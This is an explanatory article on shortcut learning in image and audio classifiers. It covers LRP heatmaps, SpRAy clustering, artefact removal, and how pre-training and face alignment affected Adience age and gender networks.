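Their method, Bayesian LRP, replaces the single network with many slightly different versions of it. VGG16 uses dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some of the units at each step. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Bykov and colleagues left it on, so each run used a different random set of units. They computed a separate LRP heatmap for each run and found about 100 runs to be enough. For each pixel, they then took percentiles of the relevance values across all the runs. A pixel's 5th percentile is positive if its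 relevance is positive in 97 of 100 runs, but zero or negative if its relevance is positive in only 90. A heatmap of 5th percentiles therefore keeps only the positive evidence found in almost all versions of the network.

This can remove a lot from a heatmap. On a photograph of a castle, ordinary LRP gave positive relevance to both the castle and a nearby lamppost. In the 5th-percentile heatmap, the castle was still positive, but the lamppost was negative. The horse tag in the bottom left corner of the example pictures still had high relevance for the class "horse" at the 5th percentile.

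Deep networks can therefore learn to use the tag, at least as far as LRP can show. Bach and colleagues had evidence from only one network when they wrote that deep networks base their decisions on the object and ignore its context. Even that network used the surroundings for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear in the same room. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that it also used a different shortcut for aeroplanes.

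The VGG16 result also makes image size a less likely explanation for the difference in 2015. Bykov and colleagues scaled the shorter side of each picture to 224 pixels, so a 4:3 landscape photograph would be 224 pixels high in their study and 192 in the earlier one. Their network used the tag at a resolution only about 17% higher than the earlier network had. The training images remain a strong candidate, since VGG16 learned from the edition with the tags.

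It is less clear what the result means for pre-training. Bykov and colleagues say they reduced the outputs of a standard VGG16 from 1,000 to 20. The 1,000 outputs match the ImageNet classes, so they may have started from a network already trained on ImageNet. If so, pre-training did not stop it from learning the shortcut. But although they state that they used a pre-trained network for their experiment on cancer images, they don't say whether they did for the horse experiment. If the network started from random weights, the 2019 explanation could still be right.

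The evidence for VGG16 is also weaker than for the Fisher vector classifier because it comes from heatmaps of a few example pictures. The percentiles show that LRP gives the tag positive relevance in nearly every version of the network, but not how far the horse score would fall without the tag. Bykov and colleagues report no test in which they removed the tag or pasted it onto another picture. They report 91.6% accuracy for the network, which can't be compared with the average precision of the two earlier models. In the 2021 paper, they examined two pictures from the horse class and again found high relevance on the tag at the 5th percentile. In one of the pictures, the rider stood out too. People often ride the horses in this dataset, so a network could learn to use the rider as another substitute for the horse.

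## Sorting heatmaps automatically to find flaws in a dataset or in training

Bach and colleagues found the horse tag by looking at a heatmap, but this isn't a dependable way to search a whole dataset. PASCAL VOC 2007 has nearly 10,000 photographs, each with a separate heatmap for every combination of model and class. People also tend to notice what they expect to see. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed a shortcut that turned up only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

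That program was spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced in the same 2019 paper. It groups the heatmaps of one class at a time, and a person then looks at a few examples from each group instead of every heatmap.

### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every image in the class. The images have different shapes, so it lays a grid of 20 by 20 cells over each heatmap and adds up the relevance in each cell, which reduces every heatmap to 400 numbers. This preserves the total relevance, but positive and negative relevance in the same cell cancel. Lapuschkin and colleagues got much the same results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells.

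The next step is to build a graph in which each heatmap is a point, linked to the k heatmaps most similar to it. Here k is log n, where n is the number of heatmaps. For a class with 300 images, the natural logarithm is 5.7, so each heatmap has about six nearest neighbours. A link counts in both directions, even if only one of the two heatmaps has the other among its nearest neighbours.

Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they aren't, and let $d_i$ be the number of links that heatmap $i$ has. If $W$ is the matrix of all the $w_{ij}$ and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the $d_i$, the normalised Laplacian of the graph is

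$$L_{\text{sym}} = D^{-1/2}(D - W)D^{-1/2}$$

The normalisation makes it possible to compare classes of different sizes. This matrix has as many eigenvalues as there are heatmaps, and the ones close to zero count the clusters. To see why, give each heatmap a number $x_i$ and compute

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i x_i^2}$$

The smallest eigenvalue is the smallest value this ratio can take, which is always zero because every heatmap can have the same number. The second eigenvalue is the smallest value the ratio can take when the numbers must also satisfy $\sum_i d_i x_i = 0$. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces of equal size, every heatmap in one piece can have +1 and every heatmap in the other −1. No link then joins different numbers, so the second eigenvalue is also zero. Every further unconnected piece adds another zero eigenvalue.

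Six heatmaps are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first three are all linked to each other, and so are the last three.

| Links | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two separate groups of three | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| The same groups, joined by one link | 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5, 1.63 |
| Every heatmap linked to every other | 0, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

In the second row, if one group gets +1 and the other −1, only the link joining the groups adds to the top of the ratio, and it adds (1 − (−1))² = 4. The bottom is 14, because four heatmaps have two links and two have three, so the ratio is 4/14, or 0.29. Moving the two joined heatmaps' numbers closer to zero lowers the ratio to 0.20. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but there is still a large jump from 0.20 to 1.17, called an eigengap, which indicates two clusters. In the last row the jump comes after the first eigenvalue, so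 there is only one cluster.

Lapuschkin and colleagues show the limits of this with points drawn from four bell-shaped distributions centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are exactly zero. At 0.4, they are slightly above zero and the gap after them is still clear. At 0.8, the groups overlap so much that no distinct gap remains.

The researchers use the gap to estimate the number of clusters, then assign each heatmap to a cluster with a standard clustering algorithm, using the eigenvectors as coordinates. They also plot the heatmaps in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other.

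### Four clusters of horse pictures

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. In one cluster, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. In the other two, it was on the copyright tag, one with portrait pictures and the other with landscape ones.

These two are really a single strategy. SpRAy probably separated them because fitting both formats to the same square grid changes the tag's shape and position. SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance is, and a person has to work out what is there. The tag was already known by then, so the horse result is a check that the method works, not a discovery.

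Lapuschkin and colleagues found only one cluster in the neural network's heatmaps for the same pictures, and only one when they ran the procedure on the photographs themselves. The clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps therefore came from how that classifier used the pictures, and sorting the pictures by appearance would not have revealed them.

They also ranked all 20 classes by the second eigenvalue, where a low value suggests separate clusters. For the Fisher vector classifier, horses came first and boats second, with a noticeable gap before cars in third. Comparing the two models' average precision would have pointed to birds, dogs and sheep instead, where the models differed most. Their scores for horses, boats and aeroplanes were close to equal.

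Measuring performance on groups of pictures can also mislead when the pictures in a group share more than one feature. Both models recognised horses more often in pictures with hurdles, but this does not show that both used the hurdles. Horses at hurdles are often photographed from the front in mid-jump, so they fill a tall, narrow box. The network found every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest boxes. Its relevance in those pictures was on the horse and the rider's knees, whereas the Fisher vector classifier's was on the hurdle. Painting out the hurdles would directly test whether each model used them.

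### Aeroplanes and the padded border

The eigenvalues for the neural network's aeroplane heatmaps had several unusually large gaps. In one small cluster of these heatmaps, the relevance ran along the top and bottom edges of the image, which weren't part of the photographs.

The network needs square inputs, so Bach and colleagues had filled out each picture by repeating its border pixels. A 4:3 landscape photograph gets 32 rows of filler above and 32 below. The central crop removes some of this but leaves about 17 rows at each edge, a total of 15% of the input. In aeroplane pictures the border is often blue sky, so the filler is a smooth blue strip. The network had learned to treat such strips as evidence for an aeroplane.

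Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by making the test pictures square in five other ways. They mirrored the picture at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the border with sky blue, a random plain colour or random noise. On aeroplane pictures, all five lowered the average aeroplane score compared with repeating the border pixels. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour did. In two example pictures, sky blue raised the score slightly.

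The noise result alone would be weak evidence, because noise is unlike anything in the training data. But the relevance in the middle of the picture hardly changed when the border was noise, which suggests that the network could still use the aeroplane normally. Sky blue and a random colour are equally smooth, so the difference between their results must come from the colour.

Pictures without aeroplanes gave better evidence. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered their aeroplane scores too, but filling the border with a suitable plain colour raised them. The effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which have filler at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 portrait ones, which have it at the sides. This matches the heatmaps, where relevance was mostly at the top and bottom. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because a camera pointed at the sky leaves out roofs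 and trees.

The network used the surroundings relatively little for aeroplanes overall, so the border was not its main evidence. The reported results are average changes in score, which don't show how many pictures would change class. Still, the cause is unusually clear. The photographs and their labels were correct, and the strips appeared only because of how the researchers prepared the pictures for training. Removing the horse tag's influence requires editing or replacing photographs, but here changing the padding and retraining the network may be enough.

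### Ranking a thousand classes by suspicion

A person can read the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which is too many to read by hand. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) therefore gives each class a single score for how cleanly its heatmaps separate. To compute the score, it uses the eigenvectors as coordinates for the heatmaps, groups the heatmaps into clusters, and compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them.

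Suppose a clustering of heatmaps on a line puts those at 0 and 1 in one group and those at 9 and 10 in another. The group means are 0.5 and 9.5, and the overall mean is 5. The squared distances from the group means to the overall mean add up to 40.5, and the squared distances from the heatmaps to their own group means add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. If the second group were at 2 and 3 instead, the ratio would be only 2. Anders and colleagues normalise this ratio and average it over several clusterings, because nobody knows in advance how many strategies a model uses for a class.

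They tested the score on VGG16, the 16-layer network that Bykov and colleagues also used, and examined the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones by hand. Among the top 20, the score predicted well which classes contained a likely shortcut. In the other two groups it did little better than chance, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained one. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as a likely shortcut, which they acknowledge was subjective.

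The clusters pointed to a variety of features.

| ImageNet class | What the images in a cluster shared |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same computer-drawn lid, seen from the same angle on a white background |
| Garbage truck | A watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre; another watermark at the bottom right |
| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
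| Stole (a shawl) | Mannequin heads; rounded picture corners |
| Jigsaw puzzle | The outlines of the pieces |
| Ocarina (a small wind instrument) | A coloured pattern |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

Some of these are clearly artefacts, but the outlines of the pieces are arguably what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. A cluster can also be legitimate. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of the 32 clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of upper bodies came third.

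Anders and colleagues also separated the upper bodies best when they clustered the relevance of units inside the network instead of pixels. Clustering pixel relevance worked best for laptop lids and mountain bike borders, which look nearly the same in every affected picture. Units in deeper layers can respond to a body or a head wherever it appears, so they are better suited to features that vary.

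One can also look for odd images in the network's internal activations, without using heatmaps. Anders and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs, adding a grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images. A standard outlier test on the activations did no better than chance at finding the altered images. The same test worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes. In those pictures the patch was the only evidence for the label, whereas a real aeroplane provides plenty of other evidence. This explains why natural shortcuts are hard to find, but the experiment doesn't show that SpRAy would have found the patch on real aeroplanes.

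SpRAy missed some shortcuts in a test on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, the researchers trained a network on data in which 20% of that digit's images were coloured. They then coloured the whole validation set to measure how much each network had learned to rely on the colour. For 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from about 98% to below 30%, and the separability score was correctly high. The network trained with coloured eights also tended to mistake other coloured digits for eights, but its score was close to zero. For ones, the score was high although the colour caused comparatively little confusion.

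### Removing an artefact to test the diagnosis

A cluster doesn't prove that the model depends on the feature its images share. Anders and colleagues tested suspected artefacts by trying to remove the model's reliance on them. If the model depends on a watermark, adding it to every validation image should cause many mistakes, and a repaired model should make fewer. If the model doesn't use the watermark, neither adding it nor repairing the model should change the number of mistakes much. Accuracy on the ordinary validation set can't show whether the model depends on the watermark, because a shortcut that works on those images raises accuracy and a successful repair may lower it.

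One repair method adds the artefact to images of every class and then continues the training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any particular class. On the coloured digits, where the shortcut was known, some networks got only 10% right when every test image was coloured. After the extra training, all the networks did nearly as well on the coloured images as on ordinary test images, where they got about 99% right.

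The other method leaves the network's weights alone. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v$ for the artefact. An extra layer then replaces the activations $x$ with

$$h(x) = (I - vv^T)x + vv^Tz$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average for images without the artefact. If $v$ = (1, 0), $z$ = (0.2, 4) and an image has activations (3, 5), the result is (0.2, 5). The layer resets the part that represents the artefact and keeps the rest. This works only as well as $v$ captures the artefact and nothing else.

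For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues repaired VGG16 by training it further on 100 classes. They compared it with a copy given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images, then added each artefact to all the validation images. Jigsaw outlines made the unrepaired copy's accuracy collapse, while the repaired model still classified about half the images correctly. The repair also clearly helped with the Chinese characters and helped slightly with the mannequin heads. The garbage truck watermark, the rounded corners and the second carton watermark had little effect on either model.

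The garbage truck result shows that a distinct cluster doesn't always reveal a feature that causes many mistakes. The watermark had high relevance, and the affected images were far from the rest of the class on the map, yet adding the watermark to every image caused few mistakes. It may raise the garbage truck score, but not above the score of the correct class. A heatmap can correctly show that a feature contributes to a score even if the feature rarely changes the prediction.

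Some artefacts, such as mannequin heads, look different in every picture, so there is no single patch to paste. For these, the researchers added the direction $v$ to the activations instead. This makes the test partly circular, because the same direction causes the damage and guides the repair, so they also computed heatmaps to check what $v$ represented. For mannequin heads, $v$ mostly represented the heads in a deep layer, but in an earlier layer it also included the stole itself. For the ocarina, the repair did not remove the relevance from the whole coloured pattern.

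Anders and colleagues also applied the method, without retraining, to two other datasets, but not to search for unknown artefacts. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion photographs, the known artefact is a coloured plaster, which appears beside the lesion only in pictures of benign moles. A network might therefore take a plaster next to a melanoma as evidence that the lesion is harmless. When they added the plaster direction in a deep layer, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and that of a benign mole rose from 0.51 to 0.94. The repair brought these back to about 0.96 and 0.52. On real pictures with plasters, it also moved relevance from the plaster to the mole. The probabilities come from the training images, because the official test set has no labels, and the network was not tested on real photographs of melanomas with plasters beside them.

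The other dataset was Adience, a collection of face photographs, on which the researchers trained a network to classify gender. The men in it often wear shirt collars, and the women rarely do. The researchers hand-picked pictures of men with and without collars to find the direction. Adding this direction in a deep layer raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but the repair then lowered it to 0.40, well below its starting value. The network may have relied heavily on collars, or the direction may have included other features common among the men, such as uncovered ears. The heatmaps support the second explanation, because the repair also reduced the relevance of ears. In one picture of a woman with a collar, it even increased the collar's relevance. The repair introduced more mistakes than it corrected, so accuracy fell.

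### When the clusters have to serve as labels

Most repair methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut, and labelling them by hand is often impractical. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to provide the labels. They compared five repair methods on artificial and real images, with little training data and shortcuts that almost always matched the class. Four of the methods need each image's group, which is its class combined with whether the shortcut is present. They ran these four once with the true groups and once with groups obtained from SpRAy.

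SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when some groups were very small. The horse tag was easy to find because it was a simple mark near one corner and appeared in a fifth of the pictures. Small groups are difficult partly because SpRAy builds its graph by linking each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. If each heatmap has six nearest neighbours, a heatmap in a group of four can link to only three others in its group, so at least three of its links must lead outside. The group therefore can't form a separate piece of the graph, however distinctive its heatmaps are.

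This is a serious weakness because the small groups contain the images most needed for a repair, those where the shortcut and the class don't match. These images are also scarce in the validation data, and Delzer and Bender found that this made choosing between models or settings unreliable. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved performance most consistently. It adds altered images designed to break the link between shortcut and class, and it is the only one of the five methods that needs no group labels. Bender was the lead author of the paper that introduced it, so confirmation by other researchers would be useful. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy for labelling groups automatically.

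### Shortcuts that move and shortcuts that are always there

SpRAy also has trouble with shortcuts that change position, because it compares heatmaps cell by cell. Suppose two heatmaps each have a relevance of 1 in the single cell containing a tag, and zero everywhere else. If the tags are in the same cell, the heatmaps are identical. If the tags are in different cells, the distance between the heatmaps is √2, which is greater than the distance of 1 between either of them and a heatmap with no relevance at all. A coarser grid helps if the tag moves only slightly. For larger movements, it may help to cluster relevance in deeper layers, as with the upper bodies.

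If a shortcut is present in every image of a class, the heatmaps may not separate into clusters. Model B in the toy example relies on the tag in every picture of the object, so all its heatmaps are the same and form one cluster. Similarly, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the Fisher vector classifier's reliance on open sky for aeroplanes much less apparent in the eigenvalues than on the t-SNE map. Averaging the heatmaps is a better way to find such shortcuts.

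Shortcuts can also be in the same place as the object. In the coloured digits, relevance falls on the digit itself whether the classifier uses its shape or its colour. Anders and colleagues kept the relevance of the red, green and blue values separate because they knew the shortcut was a colour. Heatmaps usually show the sum of the three, which would have hidden much of the difference between using shape and using colour.

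### Finding recurring sounds in explanations

Putting explanations into words may avoid the dependence on position. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for sound in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They divided a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silenced different combinations of pieces, and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They fitted a second model to these results to estimate how important each piece was. They then kept the most important 10% of the recording and silenced the rest.

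Six audio-language models then write text captions describing the sounds that are left. For each of the six, a language model reads the captions from 30 recordings of a class and lists five recurring sounds that distinguish the class. The final list includes only sounds listed for at least three of the six models. Laughter can therefore be recognised at any point in a recording.

To test the method, Bolaños and colleagues chose five target sounds and paired each with another that often accompanies it. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings where the target always came with the other sound and one on recordings without it. They scored each classifier by averaging the share of target recordings it recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected. A classifier that ignored the recording would score 0.5. The table shows the classifiers trained with the accompanying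 sound.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with the accompanying sound | Score without it | Description of the accompanying sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four classifiers did significantly worse without the accompanying sound, so they had learned the shortcut. The liquid classifier did only a little better than chance without the sound. The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts, and it named none of these three for the classifiers trained without the accompanying sound. It also correctly left out the clock for the dog classifier. The result is promising, but it comes from only five pairs, with about 50 test recordings per class.

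The captions also introduced mistakes. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the final list included "explosion", apparently because the audio-language models misidentified the clapping, and "beep", which may have been music cut off abruptly. Half of the 30 applause recordings had music-related tags, and Bolaños and colleagues present "beep" as a sign that the method can also find shortcuts nobody planted, but they report no test of whether the classifier relied on the music. The rule that at least three models must agree kept "explosion" but discarded "wind" for the bird recordings, because only one of the six models recognised the wind.

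## How architecture, pre-training and face alignment changed what age and gender classifiers used

The two horse classifiers differed in so many ways that comparing them couldn't show why they had learned different strategies. In 2017, Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained networks to recognise age and gender from photographs of faces, and varied the architecture, starting weights and image preparation separately.

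The photographs came from Adience, a benchmark of 26,580 pictures of 2,284 people. Each picture is labelled with a gender, male or female, and one of eight age groups, from 0–2 to 60 and over. Researchers divide the pictures into five parts and train five times, each time holding back a different part for testing. They don't use all of the pictures, and *How Transferable are CNN-based Features for Age and Gender Classification?* (2016) lists 17,393 in the first of the five divisions, with 11,703 for training, 1,312 for validation and 4,378 for testing.

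### Which combinations the researchers trained

The classifiers used four architectures. CaffeNet has five convolutional layers, and AdienceNet is a similar but smaller network with three. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with very small filters, and GoogleNet applies filters of several sizes in parallel.

The networks started from random weights, from weights trained on ImageNet, or from weights trained on IMDB-WIKI, a set of 523,051 faces from Wikipedia and the film site IMDb. The IMDB-WIKI weights came from networks that started from ImageNet weights and were trained to sort faces into 101 age categories.

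Adience comes in two versions that align faces differently. Rotation alignment only turns each picture until the face is roughly level. In-plane alignment also shifts and stretches the picture to bring the facial features close to standard positions. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained networks on each version and on a mixture of the two, which contained every photograph twice.

This makes 36 possible combinations, of which they trained 19 for each task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for age and then gender, with a dash for each combination they did not run. They tested the mixture-trained networks on rotated faces and the others on the alignment used in training.

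| Starting weights and training faces | AdienceNet | CaffeNet | GoogleNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, in-plane | 51.4 / 88.1 | 52.1 / 87.4 | 54.3 / 87.9 | – |
| Random, rotated | 51.9 / 88.3 | 52.3 / 87.8 | 53.3 / 88.9 | – |
| Random, mixture | 53.6 / 89.0 | 54.3 / 88.8 | 56.2 / 89.7 | – |
| ImageNet, in-plane | – | 51.6 / 89.9 | 56.2 / 91.0 | 53.6 / 92.0 |
| ImageNet, rotated | – | 52.1 / 90.6 | 57.4 / 91.6 | – |
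| ImageNet, mixture | – | 52.8 / 90.6 | 58.5 / 91.7 | 56.5 / 92.6 |
| IMDB-WIKI, in-plane | – | – | – | 59.7 / 90.5 |
| IMDB-WIKI, rotated | – | – | – | – |
| IMDB-WIKI, mixture | – | – | – | 62.8 / 92.2 |

No pre-trained weights were available for AdienceNet, and training VGG-16 in every setting would have taken too long. As a result, random and ImageNet weights can be compared only on CaffeNet and GoogleNet, and ImageNet and IMDB-WIKI weights only on VGG-16.

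ImageNet weights improved GoogleNet in every setting, by 1.9 to 4.1 points. They improved CaffeNet for gender but made it slightly worse for age. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that CaffeNet's ImageNet weights were worse than GoogleNet's. On ImageNet, the correct class was missing from CaffeNet's top five predictions for 19.6% of images, against 6.6% for GoogleNet. For VGG-16, IMDB-WIKI weights raised age accuracy by about 6 points but slightly lowered gender accuracy, perhaps because they had been trained to predict age.

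### What the heatmaps showed

The LRP heatmaps differ most clearly between two GoogleNets trained to recognise gender. In the one that started from random weights, relevance was on isolated features: eyebrows and lips for women, and the nose, chin and uncovered ears for men. In the one that started from ImageNet weights, relevance covered larger parts of the face. Ears were also relevant in the network that Anders and colleagues later trained on Adience to study shirt collars.

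For age, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two VGG-16 networks. The one pre-trained on IMDB-WIKI relied more on the face, while the one pre-trained on ImageNet had more relevance on the background and clothing. Clothing can be reasonable evidence of age, but using the background is harder to justify. Replacing everything outside the face and counting how often the predicted age group changed would show how much the background and clothing mattered together.

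In the best CaffeNet, GoogleNet and VGG-16, relevance for women was mostly on the hairline and eyes, and for men on the lower half of the face. CaffeNet's heatmaps were patchier, especially for men, and contained more negative relevance. Some of these differences may come only from CaffeNet's wider filters. Comparing the two GoogleNets avoids this problem because they share an architecture.

These findings all come from a small number of example faces. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't report what fraction of relevance fell on each feature across the test set, which is difficult to measure when faces vary in position and pose. To handle this variation, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, occluded parts of each face and plotted each fall in the network's confidence at the matching point on a standard frontal face. They then averaged these maps over many photographs,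 and the average hardly changed after the first 1,000. The averages showed that a gender classifier trained on celebrity photographs relied on eye make-up.

### Children's faces stretched to fit adult proportions

In-plane alignment moves facial features to standard positions that suit adult faces. This tends to stretch a small child's face vertically, giving the head an unusual shape for that age.

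Lapuschkin and colleagues show five children from the 0–2 age group whom the classifier placed in the correct group with rotation alignment. With in-plane alignment, it placed all five at least one group too high. GoogleNet put one of them in the 8–13 group, two groups too high.

Each pair of pictures comes from the same photograph, so the child, expression and lighting cannot explain the change. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues don't specify whether the same trained network made both predictions. If each alignment had its own network, the difference could partly come from training. They also selected these five children because the prediction changed, and don't report how often this happened. A cleaner test would be to stretch rotated pictures of many children by different amounts and record the ages a single network predicts.

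### Testing each network on the other alignment

Using in-plane instead of rotated faces for both training and testing changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The networks did much worse when Lapuschkin and colleagues trained them on one alignment and tested them on the other. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the alignment used in training, then on the other one.

| Network and starting weights | Gender, trained in-plane | Gender, trained rotated | Age, trained in-plane | Age, trained rotated |
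|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdienceNet, random | 88.1 → 81.1 | 88.3 → 81.3 | 51.4 → 40.8 | 51.9 → 46.9 |
| CaffeNet, random | 87.4 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 84.6 | 52.1 → 40.3 | 52.3 → 46.1 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 89.9 → 84.5 | 90.6 → 88.5 | 51.6 → 45.2 | 52.1 → 48.8 |
| GoogleNet, random | 87.9 → 83.5 | 88.9 → 86.0 | 54.3 → 44.6 | 53.3 → 46.4 |
| GoogleNet, ImageNet | 91.0 → 89.6 | 91.6 → 90.0 | 56.2 → 49.4 | 57.4 → 53.6 |

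In all eight comparisons, the pre-trained network lost less accuracy than the same network trained from random weights. For gender, GoogleNet trained on in-plane aligned faces lost 4.4 points when it started from random weights and 1.4 when it was pre-trained. For age, it lost 9.7 points from random weights and 6.8 with pre-training. All three networks trained from random weights on in-plane aligned faces fell below 45.1% for age, the accuracy reached in 2014 by the first system tested on Adience, which was not a neural network.

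CaffeNet's age results are the most informative because pre-training made the network more robust without improving its ordinary accuracy. On the familiar in-plane faces, its accuracy was 52.1% from a random start and 51.6% after pre-training, so an ordinary test would have given no reason to prefer the pre-trained network. On rotated faces, the pre-trained network was 4.9 points more accurate.

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that good starting weights largely outweigh the problems caused by poor alignment. This fits GoogleNet's gender results better than its age results, where the pre-trained network still lost 6.8 points. Training on a mixture of both alignments worked better for age. A randomly started GoogleNet trained this way got 56.2% on rotated faces, and the mixture-trained networks did less than a point worse on in-plane ones.

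Alignment can also strongly affect pre-trained networks. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) tested two age estimators built on frozen pre-trained features. An affine alignment reduced the average error of one, SwinAge, from 3.77 to 2.94 years. Another transformation, designed to suppress the background, helped the other estimator but raised SwinAge's error to 3.88 years.

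### Did the networks cope better because they used more of the face?

Lapuschkin and colleagues explain the results by arguing that pre-training keeps a network from overfitting to a few isolated features and leads it to use the face as a whole. The swapped tests show that the pre-trained networks were more robust to a change of alignment, but they don't test this explanation. The heatmaps and swapped tests also overlap very little. The published comparison of random and pre-trained heatmaps covers only GoogleNet on gender, and the age heatmaps come from VGG-16, which has no swapped results.

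Using more features doesn't necessarily protect a network against a new alignment. Suppose one network gets its whole score of 4 from the eyebrows, and another gets 1 each from the eyebrows, nose, lips and chin. If a change makes only the eyebrows useless as evidence, the first network's score falls to 0 and the second's to 3. But in-plane alignment changes the proportions of the whole face. If every feature loses half its value as evidence, both scores fall to 2.

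Pre-training might instead have produced filters that can recognise an eyebrow or a chin at many sizes and proportions, since objects in ImageNet vary so much. A network with such filters could rely on the eyebrows alone and still perform well on faces with a new alignment.

One could distinguish these explanations by training several GoogleNets from each kind of starting weights, then covering or editing one facial feature at a time without changing the alignment. If using more of the face protects a network, the randomly started networks should depend heavily on one or two features, and the networks that depend on the fewest should lose the most accuracy in the swapped test. A more direct test would train networks from random weights while covering random parts of the face, which would force them to use more of it without pre-training. If they still lost as much accuracy on the other alignment,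 using more of the face would not explain the protection.

Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Adience study, had already tested the effect of covering facial features in *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016). They retrained age and gender networks to rate how happy a face looked. On one example face, they covered the mouth, one eye or both eyes with skin colour to avoid creating unnatural edges. Only covering the mouth clearly lowered the happiness score, in both the retrained age network and the retrained gender network.

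### Later experiments

Other researchers have tested gender classifiers by changing individual features, though without comparing starting weights. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used synthetic faces in which hair length and skin tone varied separately. The classifiers made more mistakes on women with shorter hair, but hair length hardly mattered for men, and skin tone had no consistent effect. This fits the Adience heatmaps, which showed relevance on women's hairlines, although the networks were different. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that accuracy still differed between groups when the pictures were cropped to exclude hair, so hair is not the only cue.

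Editing images can also show what a classifier uses when heatmaps don't. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), a gender classifier's heatmaps were mostly inconclusive for two example faces. In generated edits of the faces, shorter hair moved the prediction towards "male", and removing most of one face's facial hair changed it to "female". Make-up had little effect on the prediction for that face.

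Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, came closer to the missing experiment. They fine-tuned 20 VGG-16 networks to recognise either gender or identity in photographs of 101 people. Half had been pre-trained on ImageNet and half on VGGFace, a dataset of faces. All 20 reached more than 98% accuracy. The VGGFace networks had more relevance on internal features such as the eyes and nose, and the ImageNet networks had more on external features such as hair, especially for gender.

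Crawford and colleagues then masked a growing share of the pixels, starting with those that had the largest relevance, positive or negative. Accuracy fell more slowly in the VGGFace networks. They may have been using more of the face, but accuracy would also fall more slowly if LRP ranked the pixels less accurately for these networks. Masking the same facial features in all the networks would avoid this ambiguity. The study had no networks trained entirely from random weights. The researchers froze the convolutional layers, so the five repetitions of each setting varied only in the final layer.

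Ying, Li and Chen (2023), in *Using Human-like Mechanism to Weaken Effect of Pre-training Weight Bias*, masked the same features (the eyes, nose and mouth) for networks pre-trained on objects and on faces. But the task was to judge whether an expression was positive or negative, and all 21 test faces were variations of one averaged woman's face. They also had no networks that started from random weights.

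Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, trained one architecture, ResNet-50, from all three kinds of starting weights. They tested each network on the dataset it was trained on and on others. The table shows some of the average errors, in years, for the standard training objective.

| Trained on | Tested on | Random | ImageNet | IMDB-WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
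| MORPH | MORPH | 3.01 | 2.96 | 2.81 |
| MORPH | AFAD | 10.36 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| MORPH | CLAP2016 | 10.64 | 8.96 | 6.90 |
| CACD2000 | CACD2000 | 4.89 | 4.59 | 3.96 |
| CACD2000 | MORPH | 10.39 | 12.20 | 7.21 |
| CACD2000 | FG-NET | 20.86 | 23.64 | 17.45 |

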